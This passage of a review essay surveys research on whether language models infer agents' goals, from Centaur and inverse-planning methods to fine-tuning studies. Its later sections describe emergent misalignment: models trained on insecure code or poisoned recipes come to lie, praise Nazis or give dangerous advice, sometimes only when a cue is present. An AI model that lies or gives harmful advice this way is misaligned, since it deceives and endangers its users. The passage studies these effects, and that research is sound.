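*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach to imitating people. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on Psych-101, a collection of results from many kinds of psychology experiments. It reads a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, and predicts the next choice.

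One of the experiments, the two-step task, separates planning from habit in the participants. In a common version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, then looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Ship 1 usually flies to the red planet and ship 2 to the blue one, but each sometimes goes to the other planet. If ship 1 makes a rare trip to the blue planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone who repeats whatever choice led to treasure picks ship 1 again. Someone who plans picks ship 2, because it usually flies to the blue planet. Researchers fit a number to each participant's choices to estimate how much that person plans.

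*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that Centaur's average log loss in predicting people's choices on this task was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. When Centaur played the task itself, its runs showed about the same mixture of planning, repeating and in-between behaviour as the human data. This resembles Andreas's encyclopaedia, where the network as a whole had no consistent view but each article sounded like one author. But Centaur could produce this mixture by learning what planners' and repeaters' records look like, without working out which ship leads to which planet.

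Critics deny that Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that, unlike a human participant, Centaur doesn't perform many different tasks. In every experiment the paper examined, Centaur continued a story about another agent, and only the story changed.

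Both arguments are about what counts as a theory of the mind, and neither settles whether Centaur represents people's goals. A system whose only task is to continue stories about agents may still need to infer what the agents want, as the corridor student did. A model that can fit any regular data could also have learned goals where the data contain them.

Changing the instructions would test this more directly. Suppose Centaur's prompt told participants to avoid treasure instead of collecting it. A predictor that uses the goal should reverse many of its predictions, while one that has learned the usual patterns of choice should predict as before. The change has to come before the participant's first choice, because if the prompt already contains fifty choices by someone who is plainly collecting treasure, even a good reasoner would conclude that the participant is ignoring the instructions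 and would not change its predictions.

### Adding an inverse-planning step

Researchers can break the inference of an agent's goal into explicit steps rather than rely on a language model to make it on its own. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each available action would be under each one. Ordinary code then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each preference is, given the action the agent takes.

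In the main test used by Gelpí and colleagues, a diner starts in a room from which only an open Chinese restaurant is visible. The diner walks on to a third room, finds the Japanese restaurant there closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. According to the ideal observer that the researchers use for comparison, a diner who most wanted Japanese food would walk on with a probability of about 0.94, while one who most wanted Chinese food would do so by mistake with a probability of at most 0.01. Walking on therefore raises the odds that the diner most wants Japanese food rather than Chinese food at least 94-fold.

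All the methods used GPT-4o and chose among the same 20 hypotheses. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave the right hypothesis a probability of 1.2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would have if all 20 were equally likely. With the inverse-planning step, GPT-4o gave it 48.4 per cent. With two other prompting methods, which have the model reason and reflect in several rounds, GPT-4o became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, the last food the diner chose.

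In a second test, with ten routes and seven language models, the full method's conclusions correlated with the ideal observer's for every model, and the correlation reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the models were asked directly, none showed a significant correlation. When they had to do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves, only three did. So even small models could predict fairly well what someone with a given preference would do, but they didn't reliably infer the preference from the action.

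The method helps much more with some questions than others. On a benchmark about people looking for things in an apartment, it raised GPT-4's overall score from 34.0 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 74.0 for humans. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's belief had changed, where GPT-4 scored 2.7 per cent alone and 80.4 with the method. On questions in which the person held a false belief, the score rose only from 42.7 to 46.6.

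In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate the rules of a situation into a formal model of the environment and the agent. A separate program then does the inverse planning. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, and compared the system's judgements with people's.

The changed-rule puzzles come closest to the swapped room. A player in a maze collects coloured keys to open doors and reach one of several gems. The written rules varied while the pictures shown to people and models stayed the same, so a judgement based only on the player's movements would not change. The table gives each system's correlation with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

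| Judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked directly | Gemini writes the formal model and answers from it | Gemini writes the formal model, program infers | o3, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
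| Gems: one key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gems: a door needs two keys | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Gemini did moderately well under the usual rule and much worse under unusual ones, as would be expected if it relied on how such puzzles normally work. Even when the rules were written down formally, Gemini couldn't draw the right conclusions from them. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, matched or slightly beat the inverse planner under some of the unusual rules.

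o3 did poorly when keys were reusable. In one maze, the player walks up and then turns right towards a blue key. If each key opens one door, this suggests the player wants gem B, since a player who wanted any other gem would have taken a closer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B are about equally likely. The ratings from people and the inverse planner changed accordingly, but o3 rated A and B about equally likely when each key opened one door and favoured B when keys were reusable.

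What an action reveals also depends on what else the person could have done. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, have a language model list the alternatives and rate them before a planner does the inference. In their model, the cost of an action is its physical effort plus its discomfort, which is

risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here *I* is how intimate two people are, from 0 to 1, *risk* is how vulnerable the action makes them, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

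Suppose two people have one burrito, biting from it in turn has a risk of 5, and γ is 1. The discomfort is 4.5 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.5 for partners with an intimacy of 0.9. If the effort of fetching a knife is 2, colleagues will fetch one but partners will share bites, so sharing bites is a strong sign of intimacy. If there is no knife and eating is worth 6, colleagues will also share bites, so doing so is much weaker evidence of intimacy. Chen and colleagues report that their model captured people's judgements across six experiments with 1,554 participants.

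### Agents written down as programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* presents a method for predicting an agent's next move without explicitly guessing its goal. The method shows a language model the agent's recent moves and asks for short Python programs that would produce them, such as "walk left until you hit a wall, then walk right". It usually collects 30 programs, weights them by Bayes' rule and combines their predictions.

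Suppose the method allows each program a 10 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, and there are six possible actions. A correct prediction then multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. Starting from equal weights, a program that was wrong twice in ten steps ends up with about 1/2,000 of the weight of one that was never wrong.

The researchers compared the programs with two other ways of using language models. One asks the language model for the next action directly. The other, AutoToM, has a language model propose an agent's goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. The table gives the percentage of actions each method predicted correctly with its best model and settings.

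| Agents | Asked directly | Inverse planning | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programmed agents on a grid, several steps ahead | 34.0 | 20.2 | 52.2 |
| People on the same grid, several steps ahead | 17.6 | 15.6 | 32.9 |
| Language-model agents doing housework, one step | 33.3 | 5.0 | 53.7 |

Guessing would score about 17 per cent on the grid and 5 per cent in the house, so direct questions barely beat guessing on people's moves. The programs predicted those moves about as well as humans did, although the humans had watched three extra runs and needed to predict only five steps. Once written, a program runs almost instantly, whereas the other two methods must query the language model at every step.

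This is a weak test of inverse planning. AutoToM scored zero in all three settings with two of the three language models, which suggests that the system malfunctioned with those models, not that reasoning about goals predicts actions badly. Inverse planning worked well in the studies by Gelpí and Ying and their colleagues, but those studies scored judgements about preferences and beliefs instead of predicted actions. None of these studies compares scripts with a well-functioning inverse planner at predicting the same actions.

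### Why a script can predict as well as a goal

Seven of the ten agents the researchers wrote for the grid test follow fixed routines, such as patrolling the walls clockwise. Only three search for a route to something. The human players acted out the same ten descriptions, so they too were mostly following routines. Looking for a further purpose does not help a predictor when an agent simply walks up until it hits a wall and then down.

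A program can also represent a goal in the behavioural sense, even though the method has no step for inferring what the agent wants. For example, one of the ten agents carries green blocks to a corner. A program that finds a green block, wherever it is, and takes it to a corner will still choose actions that serve this goal in a new layout. Armstrong and Mindermann's planning function that ignores its reward illustrates the same point formally.

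This difference between a program and a table of recorded moves may explain why the programs beat a behavioural clone, even though the clone trained on about 900 runs by the same ten agents and the language model wrote its programs after watching 20 steps. The programs can refer to walls and blocks in general terms. But they also received object positions as coordinates, while the clone worked from images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having rules.

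When the researchers moved an agent to a new environment and kept the old programs, these predicted less well than before but still better than the other methods. Humans were better than the programs at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but worse at predicting repetitive ones. In the household, where agents can't see everything, requiring the programs to follow a rigid list of states lowered accuracy from 53.7 to 44.0 per cent with the main language model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rigid form did better, but the margins of error were large. The researchers suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

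These results support the mapping account for routine behaviour, where a student can predict well without asking what the actions are for. They don't support the stronger claim that nothing carries over to unfamiliar situations, because the programs did. Whether the programs carry over correctly depends on which one the language model favours. The recordings from the room with A on the left fit "walk left" and "walk to A" equally well. If the language model was three times as likely to write "walk to A", the vote in the swapped room goes to A by three to one. That preference comes entirely from what the language model learned earlier about how people and programs behave.

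The researchers give "wait for the green light, then go" as an example of a script. It predicts most pedestrians well, and a predictor that represented the goal of crossing safely would rarely do better. But if the light is stuck on red and the road is empty, the script predicts that the pedestrian will keep waiting, while a predictor that represented the goal would predict that they look both ways and cross.

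## Language models fine-tuned on another agent's actions

A language model answering a question about a character only has to predict what the character will do. Developers can also fine-tune a model on an agent's actions, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples until it produces such actions itself. This narrows the difference between knowing an agent's goal and having that goal, because the training pushes the model to answer as the agent would. If the model learns only the recorded actions, its behaviour should change on tasks like those in the examples and hardly at all elsewhere. If it also learns their apparent purpose, its behaviour may change on questions the examples don't cover.

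### Insecure code that nobody requested

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by an answer containing a security vulnerability (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The users never asked for the vulnerabilities and the assistant never mentioned them. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

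Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another language model scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 50 count as misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o with broader tests. After fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after the same kind of fine-tuning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a 2025 result in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

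Learning only to answer coding requests with flawed code would not explain why a student praised Nazis. The effect also occurs without code. In the experiments of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code.

### The same code for a class

Betley and colleagues also made a version of the data in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes, with varied explanations, and the assistant again supplies vulnerable code. Models fine-tuned on this version did not become misaligned on the open-ended questions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that these models still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

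This control is relevant to goal inference because the actions are nearly the same and only the apparent reason for them differs. Suppose a model considers two characters that the assistant in the examples might be, a helpful programmer and a malicious one, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 on the helpful one. When nobody has asked for insecure code, the helpful programmer leaves a vulnerability in 1 per cent of answers and the malicious one in 90 per cent. Each example of unrequested insecure code therefore multiplies the odds on the malicious programmer by 90, and after three examples they are 729 to 1 in its favour. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would not change. Infants seemed to reason similarly when the adult's use of a blanket accounted for her touching the lamp with her forehead.

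Fine-tuned models may not do anything like this calculation, but the two datasets led them to generalise differently, which shouldn't have happened if they had attended only to the assistant's actions.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar comparison without fine-tuning. The researchers put eight examples of risky advice, either on finance or on extreme sports, into a model's prompt and then asked it unrelated questions. They varied only the framing of the examples. They concluded that harmful content alone is not enough and that its effect varies with whether the prompt presents the examples as something to continue.

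### Telling the model that it is evil

A stated reason can limit what the model learns even when it isn't legitimate. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example, without changing the code, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. When they tested the model without the sentence, it still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. Tan and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting. Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently studied it in small open models and found that the models could learn a skill without losing their alignment.

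Tan and colleagues propose that training changes a model most where it gives the training examples low probability. They illustrate this with a model fine-tuned on maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters, which picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that sentence, but still often used capitals. Suppose the model, before fine-tuning, gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the sentence and 0.95 with it. Adding the sentence cuts the log loss for the choice of language from 4.6 to 0.05 nats, so training has little left to correct and little effect on what the model does when the sentence is absent.

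The prompt has to describe the behaviour to prevent misalignment. In fine-tuning on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the assistant's code prevented most of the misalignment. An almost identical prompt that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

This experiment fits the idea that a model draws conclusions about the assistant's character, since the sentence explains the bad code and leaves less for the model to conclude. But inoculation works just as well for speaking Spanish, a habit with no particular purpose. The experiment therefore shows that the apparent context of an action changes how far the action generalises, but not that the model worked out what the action was for.

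### Misalignment tied to a cue

The educational models can give misaligned answers when the test prompts resemble their training data. When Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning gave none. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data when the prompts included similar cues.

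If the model had learned that the code served a legitimate purpose, a mention of teaching should have been the least likely thing to bring out bad behaviour. The model seems to have used the stated reason partly as a cue for when to apply what it had learned, as a state-action mapping would.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this more cleanly by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were.

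Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under normal testing, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the figures were under 2.1 per cent and 31.2 per cent. Training on another 10,000 examples of helpful conversation after training on insecure code alone did not remove the effect of such cues. Inoculated models also become misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt or prompts with a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning.

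On the mapping account, behaviour should depend on cues like these. But the answers that the cue brings out go well beyond the data, which covered poisoned fish and included no advice about making money. A student that had adopted the objective of harming people would pursue it on road trips too. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", in which a cue selects the character the model plays.

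### Erosion, overtraining and odd tastes

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains emergent misalignment without any inference about the assistant's character. It suggests that narrow fine-tuning may wear away the training after pretraining that makes a model helpful and harmless. Two findings in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fit this idea. It cites a 2025 result that the activations of misaligned models move towards those of the base model, and it reports that models that were better aligned at the start lost more of their alignment (r = −0.60). But it warns that the second finding may only reflect how sensitive those models are to fine-tuning of any kind.

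The paper's title attributes the effect to overtraining. If that is right, developers might avoid the misalignment by stopping training earlier, when the model has learned the narrow task but little else.

The content of the examples matters, so neither erosion nor overtraining can be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples that closely matched the harmful ones and saw no emergent misalignment. The examples might determine the direction in which a model's character shifts, with the amount of training determining the size of the shift.

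Another of their datasets, which pairs questions about taste with unpopular answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, is hard to reconcile with the goal account. Nothing in it is harmful, yet models fine-tuned on it became misaligned, while models fine-tuned on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues propose that the model perceives malign intent in these answers, because telling it during training that it was evil reduced the effect. But someone trying to infer a purpose from the answers would find no evidence of a wish to do harm. A simpler explanation is that training on odd tastes moves the model away from its usual character, and other unusual behaviour follows because the model has learned to associate these traits. This would not require the model to reason about goals.

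The incorrect-advice experiments, however, slightly favor goal inference. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers caused a little more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong ones. Goal inference would predict this, because a hidden error is better evidence of an intention to deceive.

### What the model knew before fine-tuning

The insecure-code examples don't mention Nazis or give medical advice, so the model must have learned from its earlier training how a malicious speaker would talk about those subjects. Tan and colleagues tested the role of earlier learning by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt said it was Alice and in Spanish when the prompt said it was Bob, then fine-tuning it on German answers. The model started to speak German as Bob too if those answers came with a neutral prompt, but it kept speaking Spanish as Bob if they came with "You are Alice".

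They then repeated the second stage with a model that had never learned who Alice was. This time "You are Alice" did not stop the model from speaking German as Bob. In a parallel experiment, where Alice's habit was to write in capitals, the prompt had a weaker effect even after the first stage, so the result is not entirely consistent.

The emergent misalignment and inoculation experiments are therefore evidence about students that already have a stock of characters and purposes. In the corridor, the student began with a list of possible goals, and a few steps by the planner were enough to single one out. Pretraining gives a language model a much longer list, which could explain why a narrow dataset has such wide effects. A network that started from random weights and saw only 6,000 coding examples would have no list, and these experiments give no reason to think it would build one. The grid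 network that learned subgoals and the chess networks are better evidence about that kind of student, because they learned their tasks without pretraining on human text.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. A prompt describes the teacher as obsessed with cats, for example, and instructs it to continue number sequences. The student trains only on those numbers and afterwards sometimes favours cats. Tan and colleagues repeated this with owls, using GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student and about 30,000 examples. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10 to 25 per cent.

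Cloud and colleagues found that a student model fine-tuned on number sequences from a teacher that loved owls came to prefer owls too. No one could infer this preference by asking what the numbers were for, and the student's training contained no situation similar to a question about favourite animals. The transfer occurred when teacher and student started from the same model, which suggests that it depends on their shared initial weights.

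Amir Zur and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism. In their analysis, telling a model to love owls also makes it more likely to produce certain numbers, because its internal representations of those numbers resemble its representation of the word "owl". Training on the numbers would then strengthen "owl". Tan and colleagues' inoculation experiments support this. Telling the model during training that it hated owls blocked the transfer just as well as telling it that it loved owls. Telling it that it loved birds did not, so the word itself seems to matter more than the attitude.

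Another explanation, given in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, is that the transfer is a side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If so, the transfer is little evidence about imitation in general. The claim applies most directly to open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its own fine-tuning works.

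Subliminal learning complicates tests of goal inference. If a student fine-tuned on the actions of a teacher that is a copy of the same model ends up with the teacher's objective, it may have inferred the objective from the actions or absorbed it through the shared weights. Repeating the experiment with a student that started from a different model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Skills that the teacher keeps hidden

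Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show how much a student's starting weights matter even when its outputs are right. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly.

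When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, but they differed internally. Measuring only how well they imitated the teacher would not have revealed this difference.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to suppress its Korean, an intervention known as unlearning, and then used it as the teacher for a student with random weights. The student acquired the teacher's English, but when both were fine-tuned on Korean, the student learned it much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the teacher kept addition and subtraction and suppressed multiplication and division, although one of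 the three unlearning methods gave weaker results. Students that started from a copy of the teacher's weights with noise added relearned at intermediate speeds, and more noise made relearning slower.

In Lee and colleagues' work, a student trained from scratch learned the skills its teacher displayed but not those it suppressed. A student presumably wouldn't learn an objective that its teacher had but never acted on either, though Lee and colleagues tested only skills.

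### A few shared planning templates

Researchers can seldom tell what an ordinary language model learned in pretraining, so for *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained their own models from random weights on synthetic text. The models had to make a target item from a stock of ingredients, one recipe at a time, in three imaginary domains (alchemy, farming and electronics). The longest tasks took nine or more steps.

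Before each action, a model could write out its reasoning in one of several templates. A good template names the target, recalls its recipe and checks which ingredients are available. Models trained to predict only actions solved 89.5 per cent of the short tasks, while models trained on the reasoning too solved 98.9 per cent. On the longest tasks the gap widened to 45.8 percentage points. The models trained only on actions generalised worse, but the researchers had written the reasoning into the training text, so the other models did not discover it by imitating actions.

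Men and colleagues then used on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task and shifts its output probabilities at each point towards the teacher's. Each teacher was an expert in one domain. The alchemy teacher solved every alchemy task but none in the other two domains. Yet after learning from it, one student's success rate on medium-length farming tasks rose from 34.9 to 52.6 per cent. The student already knew the farming recipes from pretraining, and the alchemy teacher had led it to use better templates.

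The students settled on a few templates that their teachers shared instead of collecting them all, and by the end of training with all three teachers they used only one. In this setting, distillation strengthened ways of planning that the students had already learned for a domain in pretraining, but did not add new ones. In one student, it raised a template's share in alchemy from 27 to 47 per cent, but the template never appeared in farming because the farming text in pretraining had not contained it.

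Relying on one template can hurt performance. In another experiment, Men and colleagues arranged the pretraining data so that some templates ended in wrong actions in one domain, and removed the one template that worked everywhere. After the student learned from the electronics teacher, its success on short alchemy tasks fell from 90.0 to 15.6 per cent because it used a single template for everything.

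Men and colleagues studied a teacher and student that had the same goal but different means. The teacher had learned different recipes for the same items. For instance, one recipe makes wool from a lamb and the other from cotton seed. The teacher solved every task. With this teacher, the student's average success across all three domains rose from 26.1 to 31.5 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent with a teacher whose recipes matched. On medium-length alchemy tasks, the kind the student had trained on, its success with the mismatched teacher fell from 13.0 to 6.1 per cent. These experiments can't show whether a student infers a planner's goal, because the prompt states the target item in every task.

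Both recipes produce the item, so a student trained to reach the goal could have kept its own recipe without doing worse. Distillation penalised every departure from the teacher's recipe, even when the student's recipe was valid. Men and colleagues conclude that this damaged the student's knowledge of its own recipes without fully teaching it the teacher's.
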